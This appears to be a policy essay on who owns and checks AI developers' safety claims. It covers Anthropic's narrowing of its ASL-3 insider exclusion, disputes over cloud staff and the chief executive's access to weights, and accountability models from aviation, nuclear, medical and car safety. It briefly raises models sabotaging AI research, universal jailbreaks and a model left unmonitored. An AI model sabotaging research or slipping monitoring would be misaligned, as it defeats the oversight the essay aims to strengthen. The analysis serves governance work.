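On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to narrow its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later, it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4, its first model released under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company wasn't certain that the model needed these protections and described the decision as erring on the side of caution.

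The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people inside the company working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against insiders with neither kind of access.

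Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's record of changes. The biological threat that the standard addressed involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights. For models that could automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

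Critics doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many employees had or could request such access. If most technical staff could, the standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights. Critics also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. RAND similarly says that measures that reduce the risk from insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. Excluding these insiders from the standard may therefore have weakened Anthropic's defence against the criminal groups it still promised to stop.

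The critics' other main objection was that a less careful developer could steal a model capable of a junior researcher's work and use it to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic's reasoning seems fair for the biological threat, at least for a model that could help novices but not experts. It is weaker for automated research, because the risk of sabotage inside Anthropic doesn't reduce the risk from theft.

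The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard. Anthropic may instead have met it with temporary measures, or concluded that the old wording was too strict. It hasn't published enough to show which explanation is right.

### Who may narrow the claim?

The process for changing the policy was the same in May 2025 as it is now. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the Board approved them. Anthropic also promised to update the public version before any change took effect. It published the insider exclusion with an explanation, and there is no sign that it broke these rules.

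One weakness in the rules was that the chief executive and the Officer could propose lowering the ASL-3 standard and then decide whether Anthropic had met it. The Board's approval was the only formal check between those steps. The policy gave no role in either decision to the security chief, who would have known best which employees the new wording excluded.

A company sometimes has good reason to narrow its claim that model weights are secure, and an owner who admits that a promise was unrealistic is more useful than one who keeps defending it. But the owner should have to request the change in writing, and someone with no stake in the next release should decide whether to approve it. The approver needs to see the old and new wording together, along with any release that depends on the change. The company should also tell the owners of claims that depend on this one, such as the claim about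 monitoring.

The public gets slightly less warning than before. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect.

### Are a cloud provider's staff "insiders"?

Six months after the revision, its wording caused a dispute about Anthropic's suppliers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them. He inferred from the regions where Claude was available that copies were in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, and would soon be in Microsoft's too. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, but Habryka argued that if an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a theft, that company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the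 machines. He also doubted that Anthropic could independently check the cameras or the access logs.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He said he didn't find Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that the promise was false as written.

Clinton replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment, including the cloud. He couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that a theft ordered by a cloud provider's executives was out of scope because of the May revision. On this reading, the provider's executives counted as sophisticated insiders.

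Habryka had asked several people about the policy, and they had all understood "insiders" to mean people who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that they had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, whereas Anthropic's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. But he had thought the exclusion was about authorized access to the weights, while the footnote referred to access to systems that process them. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way.

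Karnofsky deserves credit for his candour, but he should have been able to find someone who could explain the footnote. Its wording determined how many people were excluded, and a claim owner would have had to know that number before signing. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The current policy no longer has the list of attackers and doesn't define "insider", so readers can't tell from it whether a cloud provider's staff count.

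The AI company's security chief should remain accountable for the whole claim, since users and regulators can't be expected to trace responsibility for a theft through several contracts. Each cloud provider could name an executive to answer for the parts it controls, such as who enters the building and whether the access logs are accurate. The security chief would also need the right to inspect the provider's controls and to remove the weights if those controls failed. At Anthropic, the security chief and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who reviews major contracts, would have to agree on these terms before the company signed. The terms matter most with a provider such as Google, which hosts Claude and also competes with Anthropic.

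### When the claim has to hold against the chief executive

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are nearly the opposite of the 2025 exclusion. Once AI can dramatically accelerate research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and secret changes to the models.

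The controls Anthropic recommends would apply even to the chief executive, who also approves the company's Risk Reports. A security chief who reports to the chief executive would be asking their boss to approve a claim that the boss can't misuse the models. Even if both are honest, an outsider would have little reason to rely on that approval.

A two-person rule can help protect the weights. For nuclear weapons, the US military requires at least two authorized people to be present, each able to recognize if the other does something wrong. Thiergart and colleagues propose similar rules for critical operations on the most sensitive models and for access to the most secure areas. Such a rule is useless if the second person doesn't understand the task, or approves a request for the weights without reading the code. The second person must also feel free to refuse, which is difficult when the request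 comes from the chief executive. It would be safer to give the chief executive no personal access to the weights and to require the Board's consent to change that.

The security chief's reporting line also matters. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies requires the security chief to report in writing to the board, or its equivalent, at least once a year. In US federal agencies, the senior security officer works under the chief information officer, who also has to keep the agency's systems running and may be reluctant to interrupt them. New York's model suits an AI company better, but an annual report wouldn't stop the chief executive from dismissing the security chief. Boards commonly approve the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, and an AI company's board could do the same for its security chief.

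Vetting is harder to arrange. The SL5 draft would restrict the most sensitive areas to people who had passed the company's strictest background checks, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. The case for outside help is clearest when vetting the chief executive, because everyone in the company who could run the check works for that person.

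## How do safety-critical industries attach a named person to a safety argument?

In British military aviation, a senior officer appointed by name owns the safety case for each type of aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, the operating company is legally responsible and must put qualified staff in charge of each safety document. A registered clinician approves the safety case for software that English hospitals use. A specially qualified scientist certifies every batch of medicine made in the European Union. Aircraft manufacturers have the most detailed arrangement, in which engineers sign for one group of requirements at a time.

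The military arrangement resulted from an accident in 2006. A contractor had recently written a safety case for the aircraft, and an independent adviser had supported it.

### The Nimrod accident

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel escaped and ignited on a hot air duct near one of the tanks.

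BAE Systems, a defence contractor, drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team that managed the fleet. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the team's independent adviser. After the accident, the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, he concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to discover the fire risk. If its producers had done the work with proper care, he wrote, the accident would not have happened.

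Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations:

- BAE Systems planned and carried out the work badly. It left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished.
- The project team put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision. It didn't involve the aircraft's operators properly, and it signed off BAE's work without adequate scrutiny.
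- QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

He held the contractor and the project team substantially responsible, gave QinetiQ a share of the blame, and criticised ten people by name.

The MOD was legally the Nimrod's operator, but the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had little part in its safety case. *Safety cases* (2026), by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), repeats Haddon-Cave's findings as a warning to ONR inspectors. Operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know that the original safety case existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

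The Nimrod safety case had every role it needed on paper: BAE produced the evidence, QinetiQ reviewed it, and the project team owned and approved the case. But the team trusted that BAE had analysed the hazards and that QinetiQ had checked the analysis. Many of those involved also assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave thought many safety cases had similar faults. Their owners routinely had them written by paid outside consultants who might never have seen the equipment. Writers argued that the equipment was safe when they should have been asking why it might not be, and auditors examined the process instead of the content. Any scheme of named owners could have the same auditing problem, because an auditor could confirm that every claim has a signature beside it without finding out whether the signers understood what they were signing.

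He recommended that safety cases be "home-grown", meaning that organisations should write them mainly in-house, with their own operators. In 2010, the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to regulate military flying. Under the rules that followed, the safety case belongs to a senior officer in charge of the flying. The MAA's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that this is because the operator understands the system and should therefore identify and manage its risks.

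### Military duty holders

MAA's *RA 1020* makes "aviation duty holders" personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. It sets out three levels:

- The Senior Duty Holder is the head of a service, such as the Chief of the Air Staff, and has the role automatically.
- An Operating Duty Holder is a two-star officer, such as an air vice-marshal, and owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in their area.
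- A Delivery Duty Holder usually commands an air station.

The Senior Duty Holder appoints the other two by name, and they must formally accept. Candidates must take an air safety course before they start. They also need experience of supervising flights, a requirement that MAA traces to the Nimrod review. MAA must also endorse each appointment, based on evidence that the person is suitable.

The Operating Duty Holder relies on specialists with their own duties. The Type Airworthiness Authority is personally accountable for the airworthiness of the aircraft's design, and a Chief Air Engineer is responsible for engineering standards. This is close to a safety case in which one person owns the top claim and specialists own the branches.

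Duty holders must stop routine flying if they find a risk to life that they can't show to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Their ordinary commanders still direct military operations but may not direct or try to influence the duty holders' safety decisions. Duty holders answer for those decisions to the Secretary of State for Defence through a separate chain. If the MOD overrules a duty holder's objection during its annual budget planning, a named person of at least two-star rank must be responsible for that decision. Even then, nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the risk.

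MAA also has a rule for commanders who need an aircraft in a war to fly outside the operating envelope defined by its safety case. The envelope covers matters such as the aircraft's role and the crew's training. If time permits, the commander asks the duty holder for advice. The duty holder may agree to widen the envelope, and then owns the extra risk. Otherwise, the commander has to accept the risk and record the reasons. MAA considers 72 hours the longest reasonable period for flying outside the envelope, except in the most exceptional circumstances.

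A rule like this would settle whose assessment counts when OpenAI's chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group. The group's finding would stand, and the chief executive would knowingly accept a risk outside that finding, in writing and for a limited time.

### How a risk moves up the chain

A duty holder can accept only some risks. Under the MAA's *RA 1210*, each risk gets a rating on a grid, based on how bad the worst credible outcome would be and how often it is likely to happen. The grid is four-by-four because Haddon-Cave recommended using nothing more complicated.

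| Likelihood | Minor | Major | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a year | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| At least once a year | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| At least once in ten years | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely in ten years | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The Delivery Duty Holder owns low risks, the Operating Duty Holder owns medium and high risks, and the Senior Duty Holder owns very high risks. An outcome is catastrophic if it kills three or more of the MOD's people, or one member of the public.

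Suppose engineers believe that a fault could destroy an aircraft and kill its crew about once in ten years. That risk is rated high, so the Operating Duty Holder owns it. If they then discover that this could happen every year, the rating rises to very high and ownership passes to the head of the service. The rating determines who owns the risk, but the owner still has to judge whether it is tolerable.

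New duty holders have to review all the existing risks and satisfy themselves that each is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, rather than simply accept their predecessor's conclusions. The safety case also needs a full review when responsibility for it changes hands.

In September, MOD (2026) described a similar chain for high-risk activities across the armed forces, with an Executive Duty Holder above the other three. If a risk can't be made tolerable within existing budgets, staff must pass it up the chain without waiting to look for money locally. A risk that still can't be made tolerable goes to the Secretary of State. The activity should stop unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it.

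These rules are clear, but parts of the system are new. In its report for the year to March 2026, the Defence Safety Authority, the MOD's independent safety regulator, said that many of the department's new governance arrangements, including the routes for passing risks upwards, were still in development at the end of that year. The September document is better evidence of what the MOD intends than of how people behave under pressure.

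At Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD's procurement organisation, *S&EP Leaflet 17* (2024) normally requires different people to be responsible for delivery and for safety, because a manager who has to deliver equipment on time may be tempted to accept a weak safety argument. One person may do both only by exception, with safeguards against the conflict of interest. DE&S gives its safety delegations to named individuals, some of whom are the final signatories for safety case documents. Its *Leaflet 19* (2024) warns that work could stop if one of them became unable to carry out the role. A named owner therefore needs a named deputy, as OpenAI's nine months without a permanent head of preparedness also suggest.

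### Nuclear licence holders

In Britain, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The company that holds the licence has the main responsibility for safety and can't delegate it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, places ownership of the safety case within that company, "with those who have direct responsibility for safety".

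Under ONR's guide, a company may call one of its staff the "safety case owner", but the legal duty to produce an adequate case stays with the company, so it can't escape a penalty by pointing to an employee. ONR expects owners to understand the case, its assumptions and the limits it places on operations. They need enough technical knowledge to act on work by contractors, and they have to use the case to manage risks. The people who will rely on the case should also help to prepare it.

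The site licence turns these expectations into legal conditions. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) contains 36 of them, and several concern named people or their powers:

- Condition 12 requires qualified and experienced staff for any duty that may affect safety. In appropriate cases, "duly authorised persons" control and supervise operations, and ONR can have an unfit one removed.
- Condition 23 requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must identify the limits within which the plant has to run.
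- Condition 28 requires a signed report of every inspection and test from the qualified person who supervised it. That person must also report any sign of danger to the company at once.
- Condition 31 allows ONR to order the company to shut down a plant, which then needs ONR's consent to restart.
- Condition 36 requires the company to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety, and to document why the change is justified. ONR can halt the change.

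These conditions specifically require a signature only for inspections and tests, and an evidence producer signs. ONR lets companies decide how to sign off the safety case itself. But under *LC 14*, ONR's guidance for inspectors on Condition 14, a company should specify the qualified people responsible for producing and maintaining each document. Managers at a suitable level should approve the documents before the activity begins. The company should also appoint a "process owner" for how it produces safety cases, which resembles the Responsible Scaling Officer's role in overseeing Anthropic's policy. ONR expects someone to own the safety case as well.

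ONR's guidance also has companies sort their safety documents to decide how closely each one is checked. They sort by the harm that could follow if the work were badly conceived or carried out. They must not sort by the risk that the document itself estimates, because a document that mistakenly put the risk too low would then miss out on careful review.

OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it left a research model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Under the nuclear approach, someone would first have asked how much harm the model could do if that estimate were wrong. When OpenAI redistributed its preparedness work in 2025 and again in 2026, a rule like Condition 36 would have required it to explain beforehand why each change was safe and who would take over each duty.

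Ownership of a nuclear safety case may begin with a project team and pass to the people who run the plant as it moves from design to operation. ONR expects a formal handover in which the new owner accepts responsibility. ONR's guide also says the company should disclose significant uses of AI in writing the safety case and check that the resulting material is suitable, so the human owner is still responsible for an argument that an AI system drafted.

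### Clinical Safety Officers and Qualified Persons

DCB0129 is England's safety case standard for companies that make health and care IT systems, such as electronic patient records or software that suggests a dose. The 2018 version requires each manufacturer to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer. This must be a clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, who has a current professional registration and understands risk management.

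The manufacturer's Clinical Safety Officer approves the plan for managing clinical risks, the hazard log and each version of the safety case report. The manufacturer can't meet the standard without that approval. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or other organisation that installs the software to have its own Clinical Safety Officer and safety case. The second officer is needed because safely designed software can become dangerous if a hospital connects it to the wrong records or trains its staff badly. AI companies face the same division of responsibility when a customer builds a product around their model.

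A Clinical Safety Officer owes duties to a profession as well as to an employer. A doctor in this role who knowingly approved a false safety case could lose the right to practise medicine. This gives the doctor a strong reason to refuse, and the employer can't remove it. But clinical registration doesn't show that the officer understands software, so the officer still depends on engineers for much of the evidence.

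European Union law requires every medicine manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies that each batch complies with the law and with the product's authorisation. The manufacturer may not release a batch for sale without this certificate. A Qualified Person normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology and at least two years' experience with a licensed manufacturer. The authorities can suspend a Qualified Person facing proceedings for neglecting these duties. Britain has kept a similar system.

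Qualified Persons don't have to run every test themselves. They may rely on laboratory staff, auditors and Qualified Persons at other sites, as long as the manufacturer's quality system makes that reliance reasonable. Regulators decide whether the medicine is safe in principle when they authorise the product and its specification. The Qualified Person has the narrower task of confirming that each batch matches what the regulators approved. If the Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch, the company loses that batch, but the refusal doesn't call the whole product into question, which probably makes it easier to refuse.

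### Signing for each requirement in an aircraft design

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets hundreds of requirements. For example, everybody on a full airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. In safety case terms, each requirement is a claim that the manufacturer has to support.

In the European system, the manufacturer and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first agree which requirements apply and how the manufacturer will demonstrate each one, for example by calculation, a laboratory test or a flight test. The work then passes through several people:

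1. Design engineers and test teams produce the evidence and write a document explaining why it meets the requirement.
2. A compliance verification engineer, who specialises in the subject and did not produce the document, checks it and signs it.
3. The company's office of airworthiness confirms that the set of documents is complete.
4. The head of the design organisation signs a declaration that the whole design complies.

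EASA examines some of the evidence itself and concentrates on the areas where a mistake is more likely or more serious. It relies on the company's signatures for much of the rest.

The list of requirements makes gaps easy to see. If nobody has signed for evacuation, the declaration can't go ahead, even if the evidence on the wings is excellent. Each signature is also narrow enough to be meaningful, because a cabin safety specialist can sign for evacuation without having to vouch for the engines.

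However, the compliance engineer is closer to a reviewer than a claim owner. The engineer signs to confirm a demonstration of compliance at one point in time, and other staff monitor the aircraft once it is in service. The signers also work for the manufacturer, a weakness that became notorious in the American system after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The manufacturer selects them for their knowledge and experience, and they don't need a personal licence from the state.

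The list would be the easiest part for an AI company to copy. The numbered claims in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report are already in a suitable form. For each claim, a specialist who didn't produce the evidence could sign that it supports the claim as worded, and a senior person could sign for the complete set. The company would still have to name a claim owner who stays responsible after release.

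| System | Who owns the argument | What they sign or record | What qualifies them | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear | The licensed company, through staff directly responsible for safety | Managers approve safety documents, and supervisors sign test reports | Relevant qualifications and experience | Managers can withhold approval, and ONR can shut down a plant |
| UK military aviation | Operating Duty Holder | Formal acceptance of the post and an annual safety statement | Flight supervision experience, a safety course and MAA's endorsement | Routine flying in their area |
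| English health software (2018 standard) | The manufacturer, with a Clinical Safety Officer as approver | Risk plan, hazard log and safety case report | Clinical registration and knowledge of risk management | Compliance with the standard, by withholding approval |
| EU medicines | The company for the product, and the Qualified Person for each batch's certificate | A certificate for each batch | A relevant degree and experience in manufacturing | Release of a batch |
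| EU aircraft design | The manufacturer, through the head of its design organisation | Specialists sign compliance documents, and the head signs the overall declaration | Technical experience and selection by the company | The declaration, by withholding a signature |

### What works without standards, records or licences?

AI companies differ from these industries in at least three ways that affect what a signature is worth. They have no settled technical standards, no long operating records and no licensed profession of AI safety engineers.

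The lack of standards matters most for the medicine and aircraft systems. A Qualified Person compares a batch with a specification approved by a regulator, and a compliance engineer works from requirements that the manufacturer can't change alone. If OpenAI's biology lead certified that a model was below the High threshold, they would be using a threshold OpenAI wrote and tests OpenAI chose. The company could make the certificate true by changing either.

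A signature can still be useful if the signer takes responsibility for a judgement. The biology lead could sign that the tests are realistic enough to support the claim, list the assumptions behind that judgement and state what evidence would show it was wrong. This is harder than certifying a batch, and honest experts will sometimes disagree. The aircraft industry's practice of signing for one subject at a time still works here, because a person can judge the biology evidence without a national standard.

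Without long operating records, a company can't use the likelihood half of the military risk grid with much confidence. A new model may be in use for only a few months, and nobody has counted how often such models cause a catastrophe. The company could instead rank claims by the harm that would follow if they were false, as nuclear companies do with their documents. It would send the claims with the worst possible consequences to the most senior owner, even if staff thought a failure was very unlikely. This would take executives' time, but they would see the low estimates most likely to contain a serious mistake.

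A long record can make people less careful, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did. An AI company could become complacent in the same way after several uneventful releases, with much less experience to justify it.

The lack of an established profession is harder to make up for. The head of a testing team has no professional registration to lose and no professional body to turn to when an executive wants a different answer. The military system offers the best substitute of those described here, because it relies mainly on relevant experience, training and an outside endorsement. An AI company could publish the experience each claim owner needs and have its board endorse the appointments. The board would be a weaker check than the MAA because it also has a duty to the company's shareholders.

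Several other practices need no technical standard, operating record or licence:

- Each owner accepts the claim in writing, and a named deputy can act in their absence.
- A new owner reviews the claim and its assumptions before taking it over.
- The owner works for the company that runs the model and can stop the activity that the claim covers. Contractors may supply evidence but can't own the claim.
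- The safety case states the conditions under which the claim holds. An executive who goes beyond them accepts the extra risk by name.
- The company explains in writing who will take over each claim before it reorganises the teams concerned.

A company could adopt all of these in a few weeks, and most would be a small burden. The power to stop work would be a larger one, and is the most likely to fail in practice. A military duty holder can ground aircraft partly because their safety decisions go through a separate chain to a government minister, outside the service that wants to fly. In an AI company, almost every chain ends with the chief executive who wants to release the model, so a claim owner with this power would need the same access to the board and protection from dismissal as the security chief.

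## Who checks the claim owner, and how independent is the checker?

Outside organisations now check some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety claims. They can publish criticism, within limits, but they can't stop a release, and the company decides most of what they see. Inside the companies, the people who know most about a claim often work for an executive who wants the model finished. Almost every checker depends on the company in some way, so it matters how independent each one is, and from whom.

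### Degrees of independence in car safety

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, treats independence as a matter of degree. Carmakers rate each hazard from A to D by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could keep control. A failed rear light usually gets a low rating, and an airbag that goes off on a motorway gets a high one. The standard then defines four levels of independence for whoever checks the safety work:

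- I0: the check is only recommended, but if the company does it, someone other than the author has to.
- I1: the check is compulsory, and a different person from the author has to do it.
- I2: the checker comes from outside the author's team and doesn't report to the same direct superior.
- I3: the checker is independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The checker may work in another department or for another organisation.

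A review of the safety case needs at least I1 if the hazard is rated B, I2 if it is rated C, and I3 if it is rated D. I3, the strictest level, requires independence in resources and release authority because a reviewer with a different boss may still depend on the author's department for a budget, or on the person who has promised customers a delivery date.

The review of the hazard analysis is the one check that needs I3 whatever the rating, because the hazard analysis produces the rating. Otherwise, an analyst who wrongly gave a hazard an A rating would also reduce the scrutiny of that mistake.

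An AI company should apply the same rule to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because that claim affects which safeguards the model gets. The claim needs a highly independent reviewer even when the test scores are low and everyone expects the review to find no problems.

### Three lines inside one company

Carmakers can often find an I3 reviewer in another department. The Three Lines Model, which Buhl and colleagues suggested for dividing up work on safety cases, describes how a company can arrange this. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' version, the first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and answers to the board instead of to management.

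In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of GovAI described how AI companies could use the model. Research and product teams would be the first line, and risk managers and compliance staff the second. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that auditors would give the board a more accurate picture of the risks than it would get from executives alone. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

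That last limitation is serious for AI because an auditor hired from a bank can confirm that a company ran its biology tests on schedule but can't judge whether the tests resemble laboratory work. An AI company would have to lend its auditors some scientists, and pay and promote those scientists through the audit department while they were there.

By this scheme, OpenAI's testers and monitoring engineers are in the first line, and the Safety Advisory Group is in the second. The group can challenge a claim, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy. The policy doesn't specify who carries them out or who receives the results, so the reviews could belong to either the second line or the third.

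### Boeing's employees and the American regulator

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design better. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it selected and paid the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA in these approvals, and they reported to Boeing managers.

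Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's September 2020 report on the crashes described "conflicted representation" among the authorised employees. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The committee also found that several authorised employees knew about a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, with results the pilot considered catastrophic. It found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

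These employees exercised a government agency's authority, which formally gave them more standing than any reviewer at an AI company has. They failed as a check partly because their managers were closer to them than the agency was.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new authorised employee individually. Supervisors who harass or interfere with these employees face fines. The employees can communicate directly with FAA staff, and the manufacturer must investigate reports of interference and pass them to the FAA.

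An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and in the rankings that determine who loses work first. A company can therefore forbid interference and still punish a reviewer at the next pay round. If an AI company wants its reviewers to refuse bad claims, someone outside the release chain has to set their pay.

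### Outside reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two kinds of outside check, one on the content of its Risk Reports and one on its procedures.

In the first kind of review, an outside organisation reads a private version of a Risk Report and publishes comments on it. The comments cover the strength of the reasoning, any disagreement with the key claims, further ways to reduce the risk, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

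Such a review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so they can object if none of the four decides this. The Trust can also request a review of any report.

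It is uncertain whether current models meet the first condition for compulsory review. Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold, but the condition depends on whether a particular model crosses it, and Anthropic could argue that none of its present models does. Anthropic would gain little from this argument, since its plan for companies at the threshold already includes outside review of part of each report. Still, it should settle the question before the next report is due.

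Anthropic consults the Board about its choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies, since they would have a reason to write what it wants to hear.

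The timing of the outside review is weaker. Reviewers get the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the Officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. By the time they find a bad argument, the release it supported may already have happened. Anthropic hopes to complete the outside review before the Board and the Trust consider the report, but even this would come after the executives' decision. Anthropic may also split a report between reviewers by subject. This makes sense because reviewers have different expertise, but someone outside should also read the whole report, because a mistake in the security section can undermine a claim about monitoring.

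In the second kind of check, another organisation assesses about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. By design, this review doesn't cover whether the conclusions were right, so a pass would have the same limits as the audits that Haddon-Cave criticised. But it can show whether, for example, staff comments reached the Board. The policy has criteria for choosing who reviews Risk Reports, but no separate criteria for choosing who does this procedural review.

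### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone beyond these minimum requirements. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from the nonprofit METR began receiving "employee-like access" in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices using company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy that is too large to depend on Anthropic but has been its business partner since December 2025.

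In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

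Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. The argument about social ties is weaker than it was in September, because in November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the automated-research threshold, which is hard to explain if friendship had made METR timid. But one disagreement doesn't settle the matter, and Anthropic's criteria exclude relatives and housemates but not close friends. Excluding close friends too would probably leave nobody qualified in a field this small, so disclosing each named reviewer's social ties would be more practical.

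Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reports. In return, METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, though they still can't check it.

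### Safety under an executive who also runs research

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in mid-2026. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported on 11 July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety in August, may therefore lead the safety teams under that executive.

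There is a good case for putting safety staff close to research. They understand how the company trained the model, so they know where to look for problems, and they can act sooner. A safety researcher on the training team could have noticed Google's accidental penalty before the run began, while a separate department might have learned about it weeks later from strange results. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety work on AI starts too late, and a safety team outside research would be even further from the early decisions. A dispute about pausing a run can also end in an afternoon if both groups report to the same executive.

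These are good reasons for claim owners and evidence producers to work inside research, but much weaker reasons for reviewers to work there. A reviewer from the safety teams would reach I2 on the car industry's scale if they had a different direct superior, but couldn't reach I3 because the same executive controls the management and budget of both groups. When a safety objection threatens a research deadline, that executive has to choose between two parts of their own organisation. They can settle the dispute in an afternoon, but they have an interest in the outcome, and the chief executive may hear only the result.

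OpenAI could keep the benefits of the reorganisation by leaving its safety staff where they are and adding a small review group outside research. The group would report to the Board's Safety and Security Committee and could read everything the claim owners read. To keep its knowledge up to date, it could borrow a biology specialist for a few months to review a cybersecurity claim, and set that person's pay and appraisal for the period. These reviews would slow some releases, but the company could limit the delay by reserving them for claims where an error could kill many people and having colleagues quickly check the rest.

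### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's outside assessors used to work on more restrictive terms. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contracts treated their own terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. It offered assessors payment that never depended on the results. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A communications team exists to protect the company's reputation, so it is a poor choice to approve a safety finding.

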